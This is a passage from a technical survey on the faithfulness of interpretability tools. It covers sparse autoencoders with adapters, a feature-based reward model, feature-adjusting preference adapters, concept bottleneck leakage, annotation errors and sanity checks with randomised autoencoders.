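| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

In this experiment, all layers had adapters. The interpretability score hardly changed, but the score on the single-feature test improved. That test depends only on feature values, which layers above the autoencoder cannot affect, so the gain must come from changes in the layers below and is not evidence that retraining the later layers improves the features.

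In a separate test that did involve the later layers, Chen, Engels and Tegmark strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much this raised the probability the model assigned to texts on the matching subject. The four features tested were machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. On a scale where the original log-likelihoods ran from 0 to 100, the increase was between 0.44 and 2.50 points larger in the adapted model, with little change on unrelated texts. The adapted model therefore responded to these features in the expected direction, and slightly more strongly, but four features are a small sample.

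### A reward model built on features

A reward model is a language model that gives each answer a single score. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so it matters what raises a score. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM whose score comes entirely from sparse features.

They began by training a TopK autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features of whole statements more than of single words. Then they discarded all the layers above and put a linear head on the features:

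r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

The head learned from a collection of 80,000 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead.

The paper's overview lists only the head as trainable, but its training details also list the language model layers below the autoencoder, leaving only the encoder frozen. Each feature still corresponds to the same direction in activation space, but training can change which texts activate it. This is joint training with λ = 0 in the concept bottleneck notation used earlier, so nothing makes the features keep their previous meanings.

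Zhang, Shi and colleagues wrote their feature descriptions after training the reward model, SARM. They ran the finished model on a separate set of answers, collected the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o use them to describe the feature. The descriptions therefore apply to the features as they are in SARM, which may differ from those in the original Llama model.

SARM was accurate for its size. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2. The pretrained features helped, but most of the accuracy did not depend on them. When the team replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size,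 the largest version still scored 68.4.

SARM's head learned positive weights for features described as "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations", and negative weights for "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice". Because the head is linear, each feature adds exactly wᵢzᵢ to the score, but the feature descriptions are less certain. One of the three passages listed under "ethical considerations" is a polite sign-off inviting further questions, so the feature may partly track such stock phrases. If so, SARM is partly rewarding politeness rather than ethical content. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a feature associated with procedural language also responds to common function words.

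In another experiment, Zhang, Shi and colleagues picked the feature whose activity best matched safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores barely changed. With a linear head, each score changes in proportion to the feature's activity, so the experiment mainly tests where the feature is active. The result is less surprising because the team chose the feature for its activity on safe answers.

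A sparse autoencoder can also help explain a reward model that already exists. *reward-lens* (2026) does this by measuring how well each feature's direction dᵢ lines up with the weights w of the model's own head. If e is the reconstruction error and b a constant, the score splits into

w·h = Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b + w·e

The last term is the part of the score that no feature accounts for. SARM has no such term because its head receives only the features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues had to build a different reward model to achieve this.

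### Learning preferences by adjusting features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze both the language model and the autoencoder, and trained a small adapter that raises or lowers feature values. At one layer, the adapter receives the activations h and outputs a list of adjustments v, most of them zero. The next layer then receives

h′ = D(ReLU(z + v)) + (h − D(z))

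where D is the decoder and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The term in brackets is the reconstruction error, which the team adds back so that the model keeps the information the features miss.

As in the JumpReLU experiments, the layers that compute the features never change, so a given text always produces the same feature values before adjustment. However, the adapter computes its adjustments from h, not from the features. A user can see that the adapter strengthened a feature for dashes on a particular token, but cannot tell why from the feature values.

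The team trained adapters for two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The loss falls when the model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the preferred answer than to the rejected one, by a set margin. Training the adapters reduced the smaller model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58, compared with 2.19 for ordinary training of all the weights. The larger model's loss fell from 6.09 to 2.46 with adapters, compared with 2.74 for ordinary training.

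By this measure the adapters learned the preferences well, but the models' writing became much worse. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare a model's answers with a reference model's, the larger model's win rate dropped from 34.71% to 0.20%. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.73% to zero.

To find out what the adapters had learned, Ferrao and colleagues sorted features into categories using their descriptions. The "style" category included features for punctuation, lists and formatting, and "alignment" included features for ethics, safety and honesty. The adapters raised the share of active features that were about style by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and cut the share about alignment by roughly half. The researchers then switched off the adjustments to one category at a time. In the smaller model, removing the style adjustments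 raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing the alignment adjustments raised it only to 2.63. Per feature, the effect of removing style adjustments was about 37 times as large as that of removing alignment adjustments in the smaller model, and nearly 6 times as large in the larger one.

They also trained new adapters that could not change the style features. Truthfulness scores improved from 56.10 to 60.13 in the smaller model and from 62.08 to 62.80 in the larger. The larger model's win rate recovered to 5.57%, still far below its starting value.

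In the experiment, the adjustments to the "style" group had a large causal effect on the preference loss. Whether that effect reflects a preference for style depends on how accurate the feature descriptions are and how well the language model sorted them. The model's agreement with human annotators was moderate. The team checked that the result would hold despite many sorting errors, but that check does not cover inaccurate descriptions.

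*DSPA* (2026) builds on this approach but trains no adapter. It determines in advance which features of the response to change when particular features appear in the prompt, so the reasons for an adjustment are also features.

### Which model the features explain

The designs differ in what stays fixed and in what reaches the output.

| Design | Frozen | Trained | What the next layer or head receives |
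|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Engels and Tegmark, JumpReLU | Original weights and autoencoder | Adapters after the autoencoder | Reconstruction only |
| Chen, Engels and Tegmark, TopK | Original weights and autoencoder | Adapters in any layer | Reconstruction only |
| SARM | Encoder | Layers below the encoder, and the head | Features only |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Language model and autoencoder | Adapter that adjusts features | Reconstruction from adjusted features, plus the original error |

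Chen, Engels and Tegmark's adapted model computes every prediction through the features, so the features meet the condition that Madsen and colleagues call nativeness. The features don't meet this condition in the original model, because layer ℓ + 1 receives the activation h directly and the feature values never enter the computation.

Suppose the original model recognises French text from a pattern that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With the autoencoder in place, the next layer no longer receives that pattern, but during training it might learn to recognise French from a feature for accented letters, which usually gives the same answer. The two models' predictions would then be almost identical, with a KL divergence close to zero, but the explanation that the model recognises French by its accents would be true only of the adapted model.

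*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation taken from a substitute model first of all explains the substitute. Matching outputs is a weak test of whether the explanation also holds for the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a change to the substitute should have the same effect as the same change to the original. In the French example, removing the accented-letter feature would worsen the adapted model's predictions much more than the original's.

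Chen, Engels and Tegmark acknowledge that their method changes the model under study, which some uses may not allow. But they found that when the autoencoder is inserted, the activations after it are slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without. However, an average distance between activations cannot rule out cases like the French one, and they did not test whether the adapted model uses the same features for the same tasks.

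Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, work out what a substitute can establish about the original's average loss. With M as the original model and P as the version with an autoencoder inserted, restricted to features seen in a calibration set, their bound is

R(M) ≤ R(P) + ε + Δη

R is the average loss on new text, and ε is the average difference in loss caused by the reconstruction. The last term accounts for texts that need features outside the calibration set, where η is the frequency of these texts and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. We can't draw conclusions about M from a good result for P without measuring the other two terms.

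The gap can be very large when the later layers are not adapted. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's tests on Llama-3-8B, the models with and without the autoencoder agreed on the most likely next token 67% of the time when the autoencoder was at layer 30, but only 0.8% of the time when it was at layer 4. In GPT-2 the layer mattered much less. They also state that their bound applies to predictive loss and does not establish any feature's meaning or causal role.

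Researchers can keep the original model's behaviour by adding the reconstruction error back, as Ferrao and colleagues do. The explanation then applies to the original computation but leaves part of it undescribed. Dropping the error gives a complete account, but of a changed model. Shi and colleagues discuss replacement models that include error terms for whatever the features miss and therefore reproduce the original exactly on a given prompt. They note that removing the error terms severely disrupted the model in related work on tracing features through a model.

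The adapter's reliance on style does not establish that ordinary preference training relies on it too, although Ferrao and colleagues present their adapter as a way to see what ordinary training does. The two methods clearly taught the 9-billion-parameter model different things. With all its weights trained, the model still solved 77.78% of the mathematics problems, while with the adapter it solved none, even though the preference losses were similar.

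In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activations from a small Qwen model and 13 checkpoints from its reinforcement learning on mathematics. They then froze the autoencoder so that each feature had the same direction at every checkpoint. The features that grew most were largely about formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised its rate of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. This suggests that training partly rewards presentation, although the task was mathematics and not human preference. Longer training also improved the reasoning itself.

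When training changes the layers below an autoencoder, the old descriptions of its features may stop fitting, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that autoencoders from a base model worked about as well in its instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer tested. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that an autoencoder for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variation in activations unexplained in the original model, 2.4% after one pruning method removed half the weights, and 7.7% after another did. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports reconstruction errors larger than the signal itself. However, the autoencoders in that study received only the difference between the adapted and original activations, which they had not been trained to reconstruct, and the adapters barely changed the model's outputs. All three studies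 measure reconstruction, which can stay accurate even if a feature begins to respond to something else.

Low loss does not show that the descriptions in any of these models are correct, just as accuracy did not in the bird network. It also does not guarantee that the features match the model's own. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this in a network whose true features were known in advance. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations with a normalised error of only 0.038, but its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

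## Where a feature's description comes from, and how it can be wrong

The descriptions in a concept bottleneck are only as accurate as the annotations they come from. These annotations can come from people who label the task's own images, from another data set, or from the predictions of a vision-language model, which relates images to text. For a sparse autoencoder, a language model usually writes the descriptions after the features have been learned.

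### Annotations made by people

Human annotation of the task data is the most direct source of a feature's description, but *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is expensive and often unavailable. Shortcuts can also make the annotations wrong. The species-wide annotations for CUB, for example, give every photograph of a bird species the same labels, so a photograph can be labeled as showing a yellow belly even if a branch hides the belly. A network can match that label only by using something else in the photograph, such as the head.

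Annotators can also make mistakes. An annotator who marks "yellow belly" on any mostly yellow bird trains the feature to detect yellow birds. Even perfect annotations cannot distinguish a belly detector from a throat detector if every yellow-bellied bird in the training set also has a yellow throat.

### Borrowed and guessed annotations

A post-hoc concept bottleneck adds a layer of concept scores and a head to a frozen image network, called the backbone. Designers often have no concept annotations for their task, so they may train the concept layer on a separate annotated collection such as Broden, which covers general concepts like colours, textures and parts of objects. For example, they might train a "striped" feature on pictures of fabric and then apply it to birds. What separates striped fabric from plain fabric, such as strong contrast across the whole image, may not separate striped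 birds from plain ones.

The other option is to have a vision-language model annotate the task's own images. CLIP, for example, measures how similar an image is to a phrase. Grounding DINO, an object detector, draws boxes around things that match a written description, and a concept counts as present if a box for it has high enough confidence. Some designers ask a model whether the concept is in the image.

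These annotations are cheap, but Debole and colleagues point out that vision-language models hallucinate and produce contradictory outputs. A similarity score also applies to the whole image, so a yellow bird with a white belly may score highly for "yellow belly". Debole and colleagues found that adding expert annotations for as little as 1% of the data produced more accurate concepts than using the vision-language model alone.

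### The Elements experiment

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested both shortcuts on Elements, a set of synthetic images. Each object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square, and these properties are the true concepts. The team first trained a small network to recognise objects in images that contained several. They then froze this backbone and added a concept layer, which computes each concept's score from a weighted sum of the backbone's activations. The final task was to identify which of 36 kinds of object appeared in a single-object image.

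The team trained some versions of the concept layer on correctly annotated images from outside the task, including abstract patterns that looked nothing like the task's images. They trained others on the task's own images but with imperfect annotations. They then froze the concept layer and trained a head on its scores.

For comparison, they also gave the scores to an oracle head, which applies the correct rule for assigning classes from true concepts and is not trained on the scores. If the scores indicate red, striped and square, it outputs "red striped square". The oracle head can use the "striped" score only as evidence of stripes, whereas a trained head can use it in any way that improves accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

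| How the concept layer learned | Concepts | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct annotations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% random annotation errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, annotations from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
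| Task images, annotations from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, annotations from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained head was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy gave no sign that anything was wrong. But the oracle head got only 21% right with the concept layer trained on abstract patterns, and 4% with Grounding DINO's annotations, barely better than the 3% expected from guessing. The trained head needs only scores that differ between kinds of object, and even random weights can produce such scores.

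The difference matters to anyone who wants to intervene on a feature. A user who sets "striped" to zero expects the prediction to move towards an object without stripes. If the trained head uses that score as a sign of something else, the prediction may move in an unrelated direction.

Concept accuracy is a better check than task accuracy, but it can also mislead. Grounding DINO's annotations led to 85% concept accuracy, the highest of the three vision-language models, but the lowest oracle score. This is probably because most concepts are absent from most images. A "circle" feature that never activates is correct for every square and triangle, but the oracle head can't use it to recognise a circle. The oracle head also needs the shape, colour and texture to all be correct to identify the object.

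The opposite happened with images in which every object shared the concept. Concept accuracy was only 70%, but the oracle head's accuracy was 99%. The concept layer had learned almost exactly the right directions in the backbone's activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the directions learned from the full task data. Its scores probably ranked the concepts correctly but fell on the wrong side of the cut-off between "present" and "absent".

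Grounding DINO was trained mostly on natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its poor detection of these concepts to the switch to geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% score is therefore a poor guide to its performance on birds, and a newer annotator might do better on both. The experiment still shows that a trained head can perform well even when the descriptions fail completely.

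### When the training images differ from the task

The abstract patterns had correct annotations, so the fault lay in the images. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the concept has the same definition in both sets of images but the images themselves differ. They use an existing result from learning theory to limit how much harm the shift can do:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½d + Ω + λ

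J_task is the average error of the concept scores on the task images, and J_aux is their average error on the auxiliary images used to train the concept layer. The divergence d measures how much the backbone's activations differ between the two sets. Ω accounts for the finite sample, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer could achieve on both sets. If one layer could detect stripes well in both sets, λ is small, and with equal amounts of data Ω stays the same. In that case, the divergence determines whether an auxiliary set is good or bad.

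To estimate d, the team trained a classifier to tell which set an image came from. If the classifier makes mistakes at a rate ε, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that guesses at random has ε = 0.5, which gives d = 0 and adds nothing to the bound. For a classifier that is wrong only 5% of the time, d = 1.8 and the bound rises by 0.9. Concept scores between 0 and 1 cannot have an average error above 1, so a bound that high rules out almost nothing.

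In practice, the divergence is more useful for comparing data sets than for predicting the size of the error. On Elements, its correlation with the change in error between data sets was above 0.9, and the abstract patterns had the highest divergence. Designers can compute it without concept annotations for the task images, so they can check a borrowed data set before using it. A high value is only a warning, because the classifier may be distinguishing the sets by something irrelevant to the concept, such as the background colour.

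Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the test with Broden and the CUB birds and found a correlation above 0.85, but two data sets gave them only four pairings to compare. They also had to match concepts between the data sets, for example pairing CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body". A bird's upperparts are only part of its body, so borrowing can change a concept's definition as well as its appearance. The divergence would not measure a change of definition, which belongs in λ.

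### When annotation errors follow a pattern

A quarter of the annotations in one version of the experiment were wrong, yet the oracle head still got 98% right. To explain why, Schmalwasser and colleagues compare the annotation c̃ with the true value c. The difference δ = c̃ − c is the annotation error. If h is the activation of one backbone unit and z is the concept score, training on the annotations stops when

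E[(z − c̃)h] = 0

where E is the average over all images. This is the point at which a small change to the unit's weight no longer improves the match with the annotations. It assumes a single layer of weights and a standard loss for that layer. The corresponding gradient for the true concepts is proportional to

E[(z − c)h] = E[(z − c̃)h] + E[(c̃ − c)h] = E[δh]

The first term in the middle is zero because training has finished, which leaves the average product of annotation error and activation. If this average is zero for every unit, the layer is also optimal for the true concept, even though some annotations are wrong.

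Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. To put numbers on it, suppose 50 out of 100 photographs show water, 25 of those also show a boat, and there are no boats anywhere else. One backbone unit has the value 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise. The model wrongly marks a boat in 25 photographs, all with water, so

E[δh] = 25/100 = 0.25

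Because the gradient is positive, a smaller weight on the water unit would match the true concept better. The "boat" feature now partly detects water, and training on more photographs with the same error will not correct this.

If the annotator instead gets a random 20% of the photographs wrong, then among those with water it misses about 5 boats and reports about 5 that are not there. The errors of −1 and +1 cancel, so E[δh] = 0. False alarms on dry land do not affect this unit, because its value there is zero. The annotations therefore do not train the feature to rely on water.

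The errors do not fully cancel for every unit. A unit that responds to boats is active only when a boat is present, and the only possible error then is to miss the boat, so for this unit E[δh] = −5/100. As a result, the feature learns to output 0.8 for photographs with boats and 0.2 for the rest, instead of 1 and 0. These scores are still on the correct side of 0.5, so the description "boat" remains right. With 25% errors, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.25, which fits the high accuracy on Elements.

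The same argument applies to human annotators. An annotator who consistently misunderstands "upperparts", however careful, does more damage than one who occasionally clicks the wrong box.

On both Elements and the first 50 CUB concepts, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the backbone's activations, while random errors did not. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the average correlation to choose between imperfect annotators, but in their own results on Elements this favors the annotator with the lowest oracle score. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, while their oracle scores were 4%, 54% and 78% respectively. The averages are very close together, and a correlation does not measure how large or frequent the errors are. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that both the size of the errors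 and their correlation matter, but measuring either requires some true annotations.

### Summaries of what activates a feature

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's summary of the texts that activate a feature can sound plausible but be too broad or made up, because the model gets no feedback on whether the summary is right.

One of their examples is a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose description on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, was far too broad. Neuronpedia described the feature as tracking coding syntax and elements of web development, but a sentence about adding a button to a web page did not activate it at all. He and colleagues' description mentioned the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart activated the feature strongly.

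Stronger language models write better descriptions. In one layer of the same model, He and colleagues measured how reliably texts written from a description activated its feature. Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 21 out of 100, while those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39 and 40. A model that He and colleagues trained to write descriptions, using the feature's activity as the reward, scored 46. However, that reward depends on the highest activation a description produces, so it may favour descriptions of a feature's strongest responses over its weaker ones.

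A stricter approach is to discard descriptions that fail a test. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) trained linear heads on features from a frozen autoencoder to predict clinical trial outcomes. One language model named each feature, and another, given only the name, had to identify which new passages activated the feature. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed. The required correlation was high, at 0.7, so many rejected names were probably partly right. The test also checks only when a feature is active, so a name can pass even if the feature's exact value carries other information.

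Describing image features involves an extra step. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided images into patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model then described each feature from the captions and the feature's activity on the patches, so it can't name a visual detail that the captions leave out. Chiaburu and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well another language model could use them to predict the feature's activity, and found that this score did not correlate with the usual measures of autoencoder quality.

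### Autoencoders with random parts

A good score on a description test is stronger evidence if features that training did not shape score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues checked this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), first with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

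The team then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions that had a random part:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each feature's direction in the decoder is random and stays fixed, while the encoder trains normally.
- In the soft-frozen version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
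- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Four evaluations tested the autoencoders. Reconstruction measured the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each autoencoder and used each description to predict which texts activated the feature; guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sparse probing measured how well the single most relevant feature could identify a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Causal editing copied feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model's output then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

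The table gives three of the scores for one autoencoder design, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| Evaluation | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The fully trained version scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained autoencoders and that these evaluations cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

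Among the random versions, the soft-frozen one comes closest to the trained autoencoder on causal editing and the frozen-decoder one comes closest on sparse probing, but neither matches it on every evaluation. Over three training runs per version, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training usually helps, but often by so little that a high score alone is weak evidence.

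The directions in the soft-frozen version are also not entirely random, because training can move them as long as their cosine similarity to their starting point stays at or above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of matching a given true feature exactly, but they can match it partly. A direction at the 0.8 limit can have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. Partial matching does not explain most of the performance, however. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, the sparse probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

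The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three for descriptions, because descriptions are about when a feature is active. That depends on the encoder, which trains freely in both versions with a restricted decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Shen found a similar difference in the clinical-trial heads, where the share of features that could be named was roughly half as large with a random dictionary as with the trained autoencoder. Training therefore seems to make features easier to describe.

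It may matter less for detection. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, found that one random dictionary detected the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's activations as well as a trained autoencoder did. A random projection of a trained model's activations can still contain plenty of information, even if few of its features have a simple description.

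### Replies and remaining doubts

In an earlier challenge, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on models with random weights. The features received interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers who work on autoencoders accepted the result but partly blamed the scoring method. The commenter added that all three random-model features shown in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens. A random network still receives a different input for each token, so a feature can respond only to the word "file" even if the model has learned nothing about files. A description of that feature would be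 accurate and would score well. On this view, the test measures how easily someone can describe a feature, not whether the feature reflects something the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues also aim their criticism at the evaluations and say it is not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also finds fault with the tests, though he does not answer their results directly. Two SAEBench tests, one that removes a misleading cue and one that removes a single class, could give lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Chen, Engels and Tegmark used both, so the small gains they reported on them are weak evidence of better features. The description test was much more consistent. When Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder, the standard deviation was only 0.004. But he could not check it against known features, because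 his artificial data had no concepts that a language model could describe.

Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can distinguish a trained model's features from a random model's when description scores do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares autoencoders for a trained GPT-2 with autoencoders for a GPT-2 with random weights. Features from the random model could also get high description scores, but they did not reappear after retraining.

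## How later layers use information that the descriptions leave out

A feature can leak information about the class even when it labels every image correctly. Suppose a feature is described as "striped" and a collection contains only images without stripes, half from class A and half from class B. The feature outputs 0.10 for every image in class A and 0.20 for every image in class B. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, both scores mean "not striped", which is correct. But a head that uses a cut-off of 0.15 can separate the classes perfectly.

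A head with a single weight can use information that a feature's description leaves out. Suppose the head computes 20z − 3, where z is the feature's value, and chooses class B if the result is positive. It outputs −1 for images in class A and 1 for images in class B. Suppose a user then sees a score of 0.20 for an image with no stripes and corrects it to 0. The head now computes −3, and its prediction changes from class B to class A. Correcting the feature in every image would lower accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every correction is accurate.

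### Two kinds of leakage

The "striped" feature has the kind of leakage defined earlier, called task leakage. For a single concept i, Espinosa Zarlenga writes it as

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

In the example, the true value Cᵢ is 0 for every image, so I(Cᵢ;Y) = 0. The feature's score Ĉᵢ determines the class, so I(Ĉᵢ;Y) is one bit, all of which is leakage.

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept contains too much information about another:

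I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

Some shared information is legitimate. If yellow-bellied birds usually have yellow throats, even a perfect belly detector carries information about throats, and only information beyond that correlation counts as leakage. Leakage causes trouble when a user intervenes, because if the "yellow belly" score also encodes beak length, correcting the "long beak" feature changes only one of the two scores that give the head that information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, point out that this redundancy can also help a network, because the head has a backup when the network predicts a concept badly.

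Comparing two amounts of information can miss some leakage. Imagine four equally common species, one for each combination of belly colour (yellow or white) and beak length (long or short). The true belly colour carries one bit about the species. A "yellow belly" feature that actually responds to beak length also carries one bit, so the first inequality finds no task leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures

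I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

which is the information the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts. If C is belly colour alone, the faulty feature adds a full bit. The second inequality would also catch it, but only if the data set has annotations for beak length.

Concept accuracy can fail to reveal that a concept's score also carries information about other concepts or the outcome. Parisini and colleagues trained small networks to predict two concepts and an outcome that is positive when at least one concept is present. In one network, the head received only rounded concept values. In another, it received continuous scores, and both parts of the network were trained jointly. The two networks had essentially the same concept accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5, but in the second, the scores for the first concept formed separate groups depending on the second concept and the outcome.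 When they gave concept errors only a hundredth of the weight of outcome errors, the scores were distributed more like the outcome than like the concept.

Accuracy on the outcome doesn't reveal leakage, which tends to raise it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" feature.

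### Why freezing does not prevent it

In sequential training, errors in predicting the outcome don't change g, so training doesn't push g to encode the outcome. However, the concept loss doesn't require g to give every image without stripes the same score. The usual loss for such an image is −log(1 − z), where z is the score. This loss is about 0.11 at a score of 0.10 and 0.22 at 0.20. Further training would lower both scores, but a head can compensate with a larger weight, so scores of 0.001 and 0.002 would separate the classes just as well.

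The differences between scores are also not random. A typical detector computes

z = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations below it, w and b are its weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The detector's decision boundary is where z = 0.5, and the score depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. A bird with fine parallel feathers might lie closer to "striped" than a bird with smooth plumage, though neither has stripes. If the first kind of bird is more common in class B, the score contains information about the class as a by-product of detecting stripes.

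Freezing a feature preserves the information its description leaves out, and training leads the head to use whatever predicts the outcome. Even a detector that makes no mistakes can leak this information. In the Elements experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues knew every true concept. One frozen concept layer made no errors on the task images, but a leakage score showed that the trained head still used extra information from it.

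### A bottleneck with one concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training knee X-ray models with only one of the task's ten clinical variables in the bottleneck. A single variable predicts the arthritis grade poorly, so a model that relied only on that variable should do badly. For comparison, they gave another head the variable's true value. The table shows the typical error in the grade, first averaged over the ten one-variable models and then for models with all ten variables.

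| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Head with true concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model was nearly as accurate with one concept as with ten. With one concept, its error was also far lower than that of a head given the concept's true value, so its single score must have contained much other information about the grade.

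Margeloiu and colleagues' figures suggest that the sequential models leaked a little too, although they argued that the sequential and independent models had no incentive to learn about the grade, and described these models' results as similar to those with true values. For nine of the ten concepts, the sequential model's error was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the error with the true value, and for the tenth it was the same. Results varied by less than 0.01 between training runs. One likely reason for the lower errors is that the clinical variables come in whole steps, while a continuous score can also show that a knee is between two steps.

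The team also measured how strongly each concept influenced the species prediction in the bird models, and compared these influences with those in a head trained on true concepts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24. Freezing the features therefore brought the head closer to using the concepts as their descriptions suggest, but it still differed considerably from the head trained on true concepts.

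### Which parts of an image the detectors use

In the same study, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to find which pixels in a photograph most influence a given concept score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg with all three mapping methods they tried. The models had predicted the concepts correctly for these photographs, which came from the training set. The problem appeared in both the joint and the independent model. Independent and sequential training produce the same g, so the result also applies to features that an engineer freezes before training the head.

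This helps explain how a concept score comes to contain extra information. A "wing pattern" score that depends on the whole bird can vary with head shape or leg colour, which help identify the species. The species-wide annotations encourage this dependence.

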